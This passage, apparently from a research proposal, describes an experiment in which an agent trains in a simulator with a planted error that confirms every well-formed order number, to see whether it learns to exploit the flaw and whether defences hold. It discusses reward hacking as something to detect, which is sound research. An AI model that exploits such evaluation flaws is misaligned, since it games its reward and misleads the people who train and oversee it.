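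The experiment also needs a second simulator with a planted error, such as confirming every well-formed order number. If an undefended agent doesn't learn to exploit it, the run is too short or the agent too cautious to test any defence. If the agent does, but its transfer gap stays constant when trained on the ordinary simulator, that would be much stronger evidence for training on simulation alone than a higher benchmark score.
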